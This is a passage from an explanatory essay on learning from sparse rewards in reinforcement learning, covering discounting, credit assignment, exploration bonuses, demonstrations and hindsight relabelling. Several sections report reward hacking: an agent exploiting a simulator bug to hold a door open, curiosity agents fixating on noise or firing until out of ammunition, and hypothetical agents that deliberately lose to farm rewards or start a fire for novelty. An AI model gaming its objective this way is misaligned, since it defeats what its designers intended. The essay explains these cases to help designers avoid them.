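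A tiny return would do no harm if the diamond were the only reward and the calculations were exact, because the best policy would still have the highest return. But a neural network's estimation errors are far larger than $5 \times 10^{-32}$, and so is any other reward. A single time penalty of 0.0001, the size used in Avalon, would outweigh the diamond. The discount also makes the agent too impatient. At 0.997, a reward loses half its value every 231 steps, so the agent would prefer a 40% chance of a diamond now to an 80% chance 12 seconds later.

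### What a high discount factor costs

Keeping half of the diamond's value requires a discount factor $\gamma$ of about 0.99997, which makes learning slower and less stable. Murphy states that in *value iteration*, a method that updates the estimate for every state of a known environment in repeated sweeps, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Cutting that error to a tenth takes up to 229 sweeps when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and up to about 77,000 when it is 0.99997.

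Errors also build up when each estimate depends on the next. If every update adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the total can reach $0.001/(1 - \gamma)$. This is 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ but about 33 at $\gamma = 0.99997$, which would hide a success reward of 1. Random rewards along the way cause a similar problem. If each step's reward has independent noise with standard deviation 1, the return has a standard deviation of about 7 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 129 at $\gamma = 0.99997$.

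Murphy notes that the designer can set $\gamma$ to 1 when the episode's length is fixed and known. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) similarly recommends undiscounted episodes when rewards can occur only during a limited period. The policy should then observe how much time is left, because the best action may be different with ten seconds left than with ten minutes. As in the maze, though, an undiscounted agent gains nothing by reaching the reward sooner.

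*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) tested ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1 in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In one task, the agent collected 40 rewards arranged in two clusters. The best discount factor was 0.938 when the clusters were compact, an effective horizon of 16 steps, and 0.969 when the rewards were more spread out, or 32 steps. Higher discount factors also worked better when the number of rewards in each cluster was reduced from 20 to 2.

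The best horizon also varied between tasks. Horizons of 32 to 512 steps worked best for reaching a single goal while avoiding lava. In a four-room maze with a large reward that disappeared after 2,116 steps, the best horizon was 128 steps. A discount factor of 1 was not among the best in any of these tasks, even though every episode had a time limit. So the designer shouldn't simply choose the longest horizon, or match it to the time limit. But these agents used lookup tables, could see the whole grid and had no more than a few dozen squares to cross in any direction, so the particular values won't carry over to a large 3D game.

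### Carrying the reward back to earlier actions

Even with a good discount factor, the algorithm still has to find out which actions led to the reward. The one-step rule from the maze moves this information back one square per success. If the correction $\eta$ is 1 and the agent repeats the same route, a reward 20 steps away first changes the estimate at the start after 20 successes. For the diamond, this would take 24,000 successes. (An algorithm can store an episode and replay its steps in reverse order, but the errors in the estimates still accumulate.)

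A *multi-step return* speeds this up by adding the rewards from several steps before it relies on an estimate:

$$G = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^n V(s_n)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $s_n$ is the state $n$ steps ahead.

With $n = 64$, the diamond's reward would reach the first action after 375 successes. In the *Monte Carlo* method, $n$ covers the rest of the episode, so one success changes the estimate for every state on the route. Murphy also describes $TD(\lambda)$, a compromise that averages the returns for all values of $n$ and gives less weight to the longer ones.

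A longer return reflects the effects of more events besides the action being evaluated. If an agent finds a diamond after wandering in circles for a minute, the Monte Carlo method credits the wandering too. This error averages out only over many episodes. If one early choice raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the agent would need about 12,000 episodes with each choice for the expected difference in success rates to be twice its standard error.

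According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), multi-step returns can also be biased when an agent learns from old recordings made by a different policy from the one being trained. A good first move can look bad because the old policy made a mistake three steps later.

### How RUDDER redistributes the return

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) tried to remove the delay itself. It trains a network with memory to predict the whole episode's return from what has happened so far. Whenever an action changes the prediction, the agent immediately receives the change as its reward, in place of the original rewards. If the prediction is still wrong at the end, a final correction makes the total equal the original return.

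In one of their test tasks, an agent moves around a grid for 20 steps, but only the first two moves affect the reward. Moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 at step 2 and 150 at step 20, for a total of 100. Any other opening gives 50 at step 2 and nothing later. A learner that maximizes only the immediate reward will therefore avoid the better opening.

Suppose the agent starts by choosing evenly among the four directions. After it moves up, it has a one-in-four chance of moving right next, so a perfect predictor expects a return of $\tfrac14 \times 100 + \tfrac34 \times 50 = 62.5$. After any other first move, the predictor expects 50. The redistributed rewards are then:

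| Opening | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Steps 3 to 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then right | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Up, then anything else | 62.5 | −12.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Any other first move | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Both correct moves now earn more than the alternatives as soon as the agent makes them. Each episode's total reward is unchanged, so the best policy is too. Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy, but it keeps the original reward of 150 at step 20, so the learner may still have to trace that reward back to earlier moves.

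On this task and two others with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned faster than every method it was compared with, and its advantage grew with the delay. The results on 52 Atari games were less decisive. RUDDER's final score was higher than that of a version of PPO without it in 29 games and lower in 23. It helped more clearly in four games, including Bowling, that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards.

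The predictor can learn only from episodes with different returns, so RUDDER doesn't help an agent that always fails. Its network also has trouble with very long sequences. In the Atari experiments, the researchers divided episodes into chunks of 500 frames, and a 24,000-step episode would fill 48 of these. Prediction errors can also cause RUDDER to reward irrelevant actions. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later methods, including a much simpler one that divides the return equally among all the steps. An action that is more common in successful episodes then receives a higher reward on average.

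### Shortening the horizon

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked whether more data alone could solve long tasks. They studied *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. This separates credit assignment from exploration, because the recordings can already contain the actions the agent needs.

Their first test was a combination lock with two actions per state. The recordings covered every part of the lock evenly, so the agent didn't have to explore. The test compared a learner that used one-step updates with one that used 64-step returns, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The one-step learner's performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Both learners matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew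 with distance from the goal. A larger network or smaller updates gave little or no improvement.

Park and colleagues then used up to a billion recorded steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, which included moving a set of cubes, solving a button puzzle and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks. Multi-step returns substantially improved results on many of them without a larger network. The cube task instead needed one policy to choose a nearby subgoal and another to reach it. Their method, SHARSA, combined both changes and was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

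This is good evidence that a long horizon can be a problem even when data is plentiful. But the tasks were idealised, because the agents received exact positions instead of images and the recordings had good coverage of what they needed to learn. Park and colleagues also point out that methods like theirs assume that short stretches of the recordings are close to optimal.

Several papers from 2026 shorten the horizon with *action chunks*, where the agent commits to several actions at once. *SEAR* (2026) explains that a return measured over a chunk is unbiased because the agent carries out the whole chunk. Chunks of ten actions would turn 24,000 steps into 2,400 decisions. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) warns that dividing the horizon by a constant may not be enough for long tasks, and adds subgoals. With any fixed length, the agent may also need to make an important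 decision partway through a chunk, so *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) lets the length vary. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* keeps a one-step learner for fine detail and uses a chunked learner to correct the one-step learner's long-range estimates. This combination often worked better than either learner alone.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) shows that shortening the horizon can also change the task. In one example, a greedy action earns 1 at each step but leads to a large penalty just after the segment ends. With 11 greedy steps and a penalty of 100, the return within the segment is 11, but the true return is −89. A patient agent would get 0. A learner that ignores everything after the segment can't correct this error with more data.

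Nidadala and Guthi count multi-step returns among the methods at risk, but their proof doesn't cover the formula above, because the formula's last term contains $V(s_n)$, which estimates what happens after the segment and so can include the penalty. The risk does apply if a designer cuts episodes short or drops that term.

Shorter backups also can't help an agent that has no recordings and never succeeds. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) made the horizons of four robot tasks in the ManiSkill simulator ten times longer. PPO's success rate was 0.0% within a fixed number of steps. They then added a pretrained robot model that suggested movements based on the scene, on at most a fifth of the steps. Average success rose to 8.3% with one version of the model and to 40.3% with a better-trained version,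 which could do the tasks on its own about 40% of the time.

### A check before training

The designer can find out which of these problems matters most by running the starting policy $N$ times, with the same starting states, time limit and success test as in training. A person should check any successes that a model judge reports, because most of them may be false when real successes are rare.

If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $N$ independent attempts is $(1 - p)^N$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/N$. So after 1,000 attempts with no success, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%.

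The next step is to compare this limit with the training budget. At a rate of 0.3%, a budget of 1.3 million episodes would contain 3,900 successes, which may be plenty. But the true rate could be one in a trillion, and the designer can't tell the two apart from 1,000 failures. It would take 39,000 failures in a row to show that the starting policy would probably succeed fewer than 100 times in the budget.

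Recording how far each attempt gets is usually more informative. Suppose 30% of attempts in Minecraft collect a log, 2% make a crafting table and none make a wooden pickaxe. The designer then knows where the agent gets stuck and can roughly estimate the chance of getting through the remaining stages.

The designer can base the first discount factor on the length $L$, in steps, of a typical successful attempt by a person. A discount factor of about $1 - 0.69/L$ keeps half of the final reward, which gives 0.9965 for 200 steps. The MiniGrid results suggest trying some lower values too. If the formula gives a value as high as 0.99997, dividing the task is probably better than training on the distant reward alone.

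The results then point to different kinds of help:

| Result | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of successes expected early in training | The sparse reward on its own |
| Successes occur, but the policy doesn't improve | A different discount factor, multi-step returns or redistributed rewards |
| Almost every attempt fails at the same known stage | A milestone reward or a subgoal at that stage |
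| No successes, but a person or another policy can do the task | Demonstrations, advice or starts near the goal |
| No successes and no known route | An exploration bonus |

Catacora Ocana and colleagues note that one of these methods, which starts the agent beside the goal and gradually works outwards without a demonstration, needs an environment where the agent can undo its moves. If the goal lies below a cliff that the agent can jump off but not climb, the method will never reach the task's starting point at the top.

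## Exploration bonuses and demonstrations

If an agent never reaches the goal by chance, the designer can help it without touching the success test. The learning algorithm can add an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, or people can show the agent how to do the task. With a bonus, the reward at each step becomes

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda b$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the sparse reward, $b$ is the bonus and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

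In a small maze, a program could count the agent's visits $n(s)$ to each square and give a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. In a first-person 3D game, the agent almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 1, and the program would need another way to measure how unfamiliar an image is.

### Prediction error as a bonus

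In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) measured unfamiliarity by how badly a neural network predicts what the agent will see next. Predicting every pixel would be a poor choice because nobody can predict exactly how leaves move in a breeze, so an agent could keep earning the bonus by watching a tree.

Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), predicts a compressed description of the image instead. An encoder turns each image $s_t$ into a list of numbers $\phi(s_t)$. An *inverse model* looks at the lists for two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training this model pushes the encoder to keep whatever the agent's actions affect, and gives it no reason to keep the leaves. A *forward model* then takes $\phi(s_t)$ and the action and predicts the next list, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The bonus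 is the size of its error:

$$b_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is a scaling factor. The forward model trains on everything the agent sees, so the bonus shrinks as a place becomes familiar.

The main test used ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent had up to 2,100 steps to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, and it earned a reward only for finding the vest. Pathak and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing where the agent started. They called the easiest setting "dense", although its reward was just as sparse by the definition used here.

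| Setting | Start | No bonus | Pixel-prediction bonus | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dense" | Any of 17 places, some near the vest | Learns slowly | Learns more slowly than ICM | Learns fastest |
| Sparse | 270 steps away | Never succeeds | Learns about as fast as ICM | Succeeds every time |
| Very sparse | 350 steps away | Never succeeds | Never succeeds | Perfect in two of three runs |

Three runs on one map is a small test, but a control supports the result. When the researchers replaced the bonus with random numbers, no agent reached the vest in the sparse setting, so the bonus did more than make the agent's behaviour more random.

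ICM agents also explored well without a task reward, often reaching the rooms furthest from the start. Agents that had first explored one map this way learned the very sparse task on a different map faster than agents that started from scratch.

In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained only on the exploration bonus got through about 30% of the first level before meeting a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Falling in ended the attempt, so the agent never received any sign that there was more to see beyond it. A bonus can lead an agent from one unfamiliar state to the next, but the agent still has to reach each one by chance the first time.

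### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a simpler measure that doesn't involve predicting the future. Random network distillation (RND) gives the same image $x$ to two networks. The *target* network $f$ has random weights that never change. The *predictor* $\hat f$ trains on the images the agent sees and tries to produce the same output as the target. The bonus is the difference between them:

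$$b = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The target's output has no meaning. The predictor gets better at copying it for images like those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that the agent has reached somewhere new.

Burda and colleagues tested RND on Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where even a good player can go hundreds of steps between rewards, RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. Their best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. In Pitfall!, RND found no positive reward.

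The last part of Montezuma's Revenge requires the agent to plan far ahead. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once. To finish, the agent must leave two easily reached doors shut and save the keys for later. Opening those doors gives an immediate reward, however, and the RND agent rarely found the better strategy by chance. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that the agent must coordinate over a long period.

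### The noisy TV problem

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent in a maze with a television and a remote control that brings up a random picture at each press. If the agent's bonus depends on prediction error, it can earn more by changing channels than by looking for the exit. The paper reports that another team had observed this behaviour in a simulated maze.

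In an earlier test that looks similar, Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the ViZDoom image with random noise, and the ICM agent still learned to find the vest. But the agent's actions had no effect on that noise, so the encoder could ignore it. A picture that the agent changes with a remote control is harder to ignore, because the change is the best evidence that the agent pressed the button.

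Savinov and colleagues found the same problem in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D research environments, without adding a television. ICM agents learned to fire their weapon until they ran out of ammunition, because firing produced images that were hard to predict. When the researchers removed the firing action, the agents tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures, probably because a small movement there changes the view the most.

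RND avoids one source of the problem because its target always gives the same output for the same image, so randomness in the game doesn't make that output unpredictable. For comparison, Burda and colleagues tried a bonus for errors in predicting the next image. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with this bonus went back and forth between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated an action at random and the agent could never tell which room it would end up in. It averaged 400 points. A television with an endless supply of different pictures could probably still keep RND's bonus high for a long time.

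Savinov and colleagues proposed to pay for distance in steps. A new channel is only one action away from the old one, so it earns little however surprising the picture is. Their method, *episodic curiosity*, starts each episode with an empty memory and does the following at every step:

1. A network compares the current image with each image in memory and estimates whether the agent could get from one to the other within $k$ steps.
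2. The algorithm combines these estimates into a single similarity $C$ between 0 and 1. It takes the 90th percentile, because one mistaken comparison could distort the maximum.
3. The agent receives the bonus $b = \alpha(\beta - C)$.
4. If the bonus is above a threshold, the image goes into memory.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the bonus is $0.4$ for a similarity of 0.1 and $-0.4$ for a similarity of 0.9. The comparison network learns without human labels from recordings of the agent's own play, where images a few steps apart serve as examples of "near" and images many steps apart as examples of "far".

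The main tests used randomly generated mazes that the agents had not seen in training. An agent had two minutes to reach the goal as often as it could, earning a reward of 10 each time and restarting from a random place. The table gives average rewards over 30 runs. The last column shows how much ground the agents covered when there was no task reward.

| Method | Start may be near goal | Start never in goal's room | Maze with doors | Ground covered |
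|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 27.0 | 8.6 | 1.5 | 191 |
| ICM | 23.8 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 72 |
| Episodic curiosity, network trained beforehand | 26.2 | 24.7 | 8.5 | 475 |
| Episodic curiosity, network trained during play | 41.6 | 40.5 | 19.8 | 472 |
| Bonus for new map squares | 56.7 | 54.3 | 29.4 | 796 |

In the maze with doors, the agent reached the goal about twice per episode with the better version of episodic curiosity, compared with about once in seven episodes without a bonus. The agent covered less ground with ICM than with no bonus.

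The best results came from a bonus that rewarded the agent for each new square of the map it visited, based on its exact position in the simulator. Savinov and colleagues included it only as a reference, because the other methods had to work from images. A designer who controls the simulator can use such a bonus in training, since the finished policy doesn't need the coordinates.

When a task involves handling objects, an agent must do more than visit new places. *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments* (2020) tested agents on household tasks such as putting an object in the sink and turning on the tap. Agents that had learned to explore through curiosity or by visiting new places did poorly, even with a reward for each subgoal, because they had not learned to look for useful interactions.

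### Learning extra predictions alongside the task

An agent that starts from random weights has to learn both to interpret images and to act, and a sparse reward provides little training signal for either. *Auxiliary tasks* provide additional training signal from the same experience. They share part of their network with the policy but add nothing to the agent's reward.

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built an agent called UNREAL with three such additions:

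- *Pixel control*: extra policies learn which actions would most change each patch of the image. They never control the agent.
- *Reward prediction*: the network sees three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of its training examples contain a reward, however rare rewards are in play.
- *Value replay*: the agent trains its value estimates again on stored experience.

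Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}} L_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_c L^{(c)}_{\text{PC}} + \lambda_{\text{RP}} L_{\text{RP}}$$

where the subscripts stand for value replay, pixel control and reward prediction, and $c$ runs over the patches of the image.

On a set of 3D tasks called Labyrinth, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the same agent without the additions. It also learned about ten times faster. But rewards were not especially rare in these tasks. In one maze, the agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it picked up on the way to a goal worth 10. Reward prediction also has nothing to learn from until the agent finds a reward.

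In *Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Object-Interaction Tasks...*, Carvalho, Liang and colleagues (2020) studied a harder case. Their agent worked in the kitchens of AI2-THOR, a home simulator, on eight tasks such as slicing vegetables, filling a cup with water and toasting bread. To make toast, it had to pick up a slice of bread, carry it to the toaster, put it in and turn the toaster on. At each step it could either move or apply one of eight interactions to any visible object, which gave it 50 to 100 possible actions.

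The agent received a reward of 1 for finishing the task and nothing for progress. It also lost 0.04 at every step, which encouraged speed but didn't indicate which actions to take. An episode lasted at most 500 steps.

The researchers added one auxiliary task, predicting how each object would change after an action. The model had to match its prediction to the object's actual appearance at the next step and distinguish that appearance from 20 randomly chosen object images. This gave the model something to learn at every step, including the difference between an empty toaster and one with bread in it. To learn more from rare successes, the agent also kept successful episodes in a separate store and drew about one in eight training examples from it.

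Carvalho and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no auxiliary task, two that used earlier object-learning methods, and one that received facts directly from the simulator, such as whether the toaster was on and what was inside it. Each had 500,000 steps to learn a task. The agent with the simulator's facts had the highest success rate on all eight tasks, and the new method came closest to that agent's learning speed on six of them. In a test of its components, the new method succeeded more than 90% of the time when its predictions for one object could take other objects into account, such as the knife when slicing an apple, and about 70% of the time when they could not.

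This is good evidence that learning how objects change helps an agent learn from rare successes. It is weaker evidence that this helps an agent find its first success, because the simulator made that easier. A ready-made vision system outlined the objects, and turning on a toaster was a single action. An agent that has to move a simulated hand to the switch would succeed by chance much less often.

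### Hard-Eight, with and without demonstrations

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, designed eight such tasks, known as Hard-Eight. In each one, the agent has to handle objects to reach a large apple. The task called Baseball has seven stages:

1. Find a bat.
2. Pick it up.
3. Knock a ball off a tall plinth with it.
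4. Pick up the ball.
5. Touch the ball to a sensor, which opens a door.
6. Go through the door.
7. Take the apple.

The agent earned a reward only for the apple. People took 492 frames on average. The agent had to choose among 46 small movements of its body and hand. Colours and positions changed in every episode, so repeating a recorded sequence of actions would not work.

Gulcehre and colleagues collected 100 human demonstrations of each task to train an agent called R2D3. The agent stores the demonstrations separately from its own experience and trains on a mixture of the two. Each sequence in a training batch comes from the demonstrations with probability $\rho$. The best value of $\rho$ was usually 1/256, an average of one demonstration sequence in every eight batches of 32.

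Even this small share changed what the agent tried. In Baseball, R2D3 soon learned to pick up and raise the bat before it had earned any reward. The same agent without demonstrations rarely touched the bat, and did so less as training went on.

R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks, training for at least 10 billion steps on each. On one of them, Push Blocks, it began to improve only after about 20 billion steps. In Wall Sensor Stack, only one of its five runs succeeded. Neither imitation alone, using the same demonstrations, nor R2D3 without demonstrations learned any of the tasks. Another agent with UNREAL's pixel control added also failed on every task the researchers tried.

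Three years later, *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) trained a single agent on all eight tasks without demonstrations. The agent's bonus is again a prediction error, but the model predicts up to ten steps ahead. It predicts the output of a slowly updated copy of its own encoder instead of pixels. Only errors above the recent average earn a bonus, and the weight $\lambda$ is 0.01.

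The table shows which tasks R2D3 learned and the scores from Guo and colleagues' experiments.

| Task | Human average | R2D3 | BYOL-Explore | RND | ICM | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 7.90 | Learned | 9.94 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Drawbridge | 12.30 | Learned | 11.38 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Navigate Cubes | 7.80 | Learned | 10.00 | 10.00 | 3.46 | 3.95 |
| Wall Sensor | 9.10 | Learned | 10.00 | 0.03 | 3.33 | 0.02 |
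| Throw Across | 5.70 | Failed | 8.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wall Sensor Stack | 8.60 | Learned | 3.32 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Push Blocks | 8.40 | Learned | 1.86 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Remember Sensor | 7.60 | Failed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.29 |

BYOL-Explore did well on five tasks and beat the human average on four. One of these was Throw Across, which R2D3 had failed to learn from demonstrations, only 54% of which succeeded. With 30 more demonstrations, R2D3 learned it in every run. R2D3 did better than BYOL-Explore on Push Blocks and Wall Sensor Stack. Neither solved Remember Sensor, where the agent has to remember a colour while it walks down a long hallway and back.

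BYOL-Explore also seems to have needed less practice than R2D3. Guo and colleagues trained separate agents on single tasks for 320,000 updates, each using 48 sequences of 80 steps, or about 1.2 billion steps per task. These agents did slightly better than the joint one. The comparison with R2D3's 10 billion steps is rough because the two agents used different learning algorithms and controls. The BYOL-Explore scores are also the highest reached at any point in training, so they slightly overstate the performance of the final policies.

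The older bonuses mostly failed, but RND solved Navigate Cubes, where the agent only has to push through a wall of loose blocks and find a ramp. Guo and colleagues think predicting random features encourages an agent to move around, while the other tasks require it to use objects. When they replaced BYOL-Explore's learned targets with fixed random ones, its Baseball score fell from 9.94 to 0.01.

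### Whether a bonus changes the goal

R2D3's demonstrations add no reward, so the best policy stays the same. The agent can find solutions that no demonstrator used, including ones that exploit flaws in the environment. In Wall Sensor Stack, demonstrators stacked two blocks so that one stayed against a sensor and held a door open. R2D3 found that pressing a block against the sensor in a particular way triggered a bug that kept the door open. After the researchers fixed the bug, the agent learned to stack the blocks.

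An exploration bonus, by contrast, gives the agent a second objective. It generally lacks the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe, so the best policy for the combined reward may not be the best policy for the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a bonus of 0.01 at every step is worth $0.01/(1 - 0.99) = 1$ in total, as much as a success reward of 1.

Some bonuses fade without any action by the designer. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$ falls to 0.01 after 10,000 visits to state $s$, and RND's bonus shrinks as its predictor improves. A fading bonus competes less with the goal's reward, but an agent that has not yet found that reward may lose its incentive to keep exploring. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the disappearing signal among RND's serious drawbacks.

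Other bonuses persist throughout training. Episodic curiosity empties its memory at the start of each episode, so the agent can earn the bonus for the same rooms again. BYOL-Explore divides its prediction errors by their recent spread, which keeps the bonus from shrinking much as the predictions improve. With these methods, the designer can gradually reduce $\lambda$ to zero and finish training on the task reward alone.

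Burda and colleagues gave the bonus its own value estimate. One part of the network estimates the future task reward, $V_E$, another estimates the future bonus, $V_I$, and the algorithm uses their sum:

$$V = V_E + V_I$$

This lets the two rewards follow different rules. Task rewards stop counting when the game ends, but future bonuses continue into the next game. If bonuses stopped too, the risk of losing them could make the agent too cautious to explore dangerous places. If task rewards continued, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, deliberately lose, and do it again. The discount factors can also differ. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the task's factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved results, but raising the bonus's factor as well made them worse.

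Separate estimates don't remove the second objective, since the policy still maximises the sum. When both rewards stopped at the end of the game, separate estimates brought no improvement over a single one. But separate estimates do help the designer see which reward is driving the agent. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, according to $V_E$, it often started interacting with dangerous objects, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping in and out of laser gates. They suggest that these situations stayed unfamiliar to the agent because such moments are hard to reach and survive.

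A leftover bonus can also reduce the agent's task reward. Savinov and colleagues tested their bonuses on a task where the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The agent with a bonus for new map squares scored 8.97, compared with 9.41 without a bonus, because it sometimes ran around too much and missed objects. On a task with keys and doors, episodic curiosity with a network trained beforehand scored 19.9, compared with 22.8 without a bonus. The version with a network trained during play scored no lower than the agent without a bonus.

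To check for a leftover bonus, the designer can set $\lambda$ to zero, train a little longer, and see whether the agent succeeds more often or more quickly. It may also help to watch what the agent does when no more task reward is available. The bonus needs particular care when the goal includes avoiding harm. For an agent building a house, a burning village might be the least familiar sight in the game, and unless the success test penalized the fire, the bonus would encourage the agent to start it.

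### Exploration with pretrained models

Researchers are still developing these bonuses. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), for example, changes RND so that the target's output is a sample from a normal distribution, to make the bonus more consistent. But many recent agents get their first successes from what they learned before reinforcement learning began. SIMA 2 and the travel-planning models of Wu and colleagues began with imitation, and Moroncelli and colleagues' robot agent used a pretrained model's suggestions.

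A pretrained model has some information about what people usually do with objects, which a novelty bonus lacks. Faced with a bat and a ball on a plinth, it may try hitting the ball long before it has examined every wall. SIMA 2's task setter also takes over part of the exploration.

Most of the tests of exploration bonuses in this section started from untrained policies, so they tell us little about how much a bonus would help a pretrained agent. A bonus could even make such an agent worse by rewarding it for abandoning familiar, useful behaviour.

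## Dividing a long goal into nearer ones

Most of the unfamiliar states that earn an exploration bonus have nothing to do with the goal. Nearer targets can give the search a direction. A designer who knows the route can list them, as researchers did for the Minecraft diamond. Otherwise, a learning algorithm can choose the targets or learn them from what people say when they explain the task to each other.

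### Rewriting a failure as a success

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns only that the shot failed, while a person also learns that it would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

*Hindsight relabelling* gives the policy a goal as part of its input, so that one network can learn to reach many goals. After an episode, the algorithm stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal the agent did reach, and calculates the rewards for each.

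In one test, the agent sees a row of bits and flips one at each step. It has to match a target row, and its reward is −1 at every step until it does. Suppose the row starts as 0000, the target is 1111 and the episode lasts four steps:

| Bit flipped | Row afterwards | Reward if the goal is 1111 | Reward if the goal is 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Third | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| Third | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
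| Second | 1100 | −1 | 0 |

Every step has the same reward under the original goal, so the algorithm learns almost nothing. Changing the goal to 1100 makes the same four steps end in success. The change is legitimate because the goal affects which bits the agent chooses to flip, but not what happens when it flips them. The algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by a different policy, since the agent wasn't trying to reach 1100 at the time.

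The agent could solve the task for rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling, and for rows of 50 bits with it. A row of 50 bits has about $10^{15}$ possible states. The agent can't have visited more than a tiny fraction of these, so the network must have learned something general about how to get from one row to another.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to its target. The original algorithm solved none of these tasks, and adding a bonus for unfamiliar states helped somewhat, but only with sliding. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly. The best version used four or eight goals that the agent reached later in the same episode. For lifting, however, half of the training episodes began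 with the box already in the gripper.

Rewards based on the distance to the target failed on all three tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box because a push in the wrong direction reduced its reward.

Relabelling requires a rule $m$ that takes any state $s$ and returns a goal $m(s)$ that $s$ satisfies. For the box, the rule returns the box's position. *GCHR* (2025), a method that builds on relabelling, uses the same kind of rule.

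Abstract goals have no such rule. Suppose an agent tries to build a house that suits its village and leaves a heap of nine planks. A program can record the episode as a success at putting nine planks in those positions, but practice at making heaps would teach the agent little about what suits a village. Recording the heap as a house that suits some other village would be more useful, but someone would have to judge whether it suits any village. A model could judge and describe the result, but the program would then record the model's mistakes as successes.

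Even with concrete goals, relabelling can only use places the agent has already reached. To get further, the agent needs to practise goals at the edge of what it can do.

### Choosing what to practise

A *curriculum* is a selection of practice tasks that makes a harder task easier to learn. In *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm chooses the curriculum for a single distant target $g^*$. Before each episode, it picks a practice goal $g$ from the places the agent has already reached. Once the agent reaches $g$, it acts at random until the episode ends, which may take it somewhere new. The algorithm then relabels the experience and trains on it.

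The choice depends on a value $V(s, g)$, which the algorithm learns for every pair of states and goals. The reward is −1 at each step until the agent reaches the goal, so without discounting, $V$ is minus the expected number of steps. Six networks estimate it separately. $V$ is their average and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, which is large when the agent has had little experience with a goal. The algorithm chooses the goal with the highest score:

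$$\alpha\,[V(s_0, g) + \beta\sigma(s_0, g)] + (1 - \alpha)\,[V(g, g^*) + \beta\sigma(g, g^*)]$$

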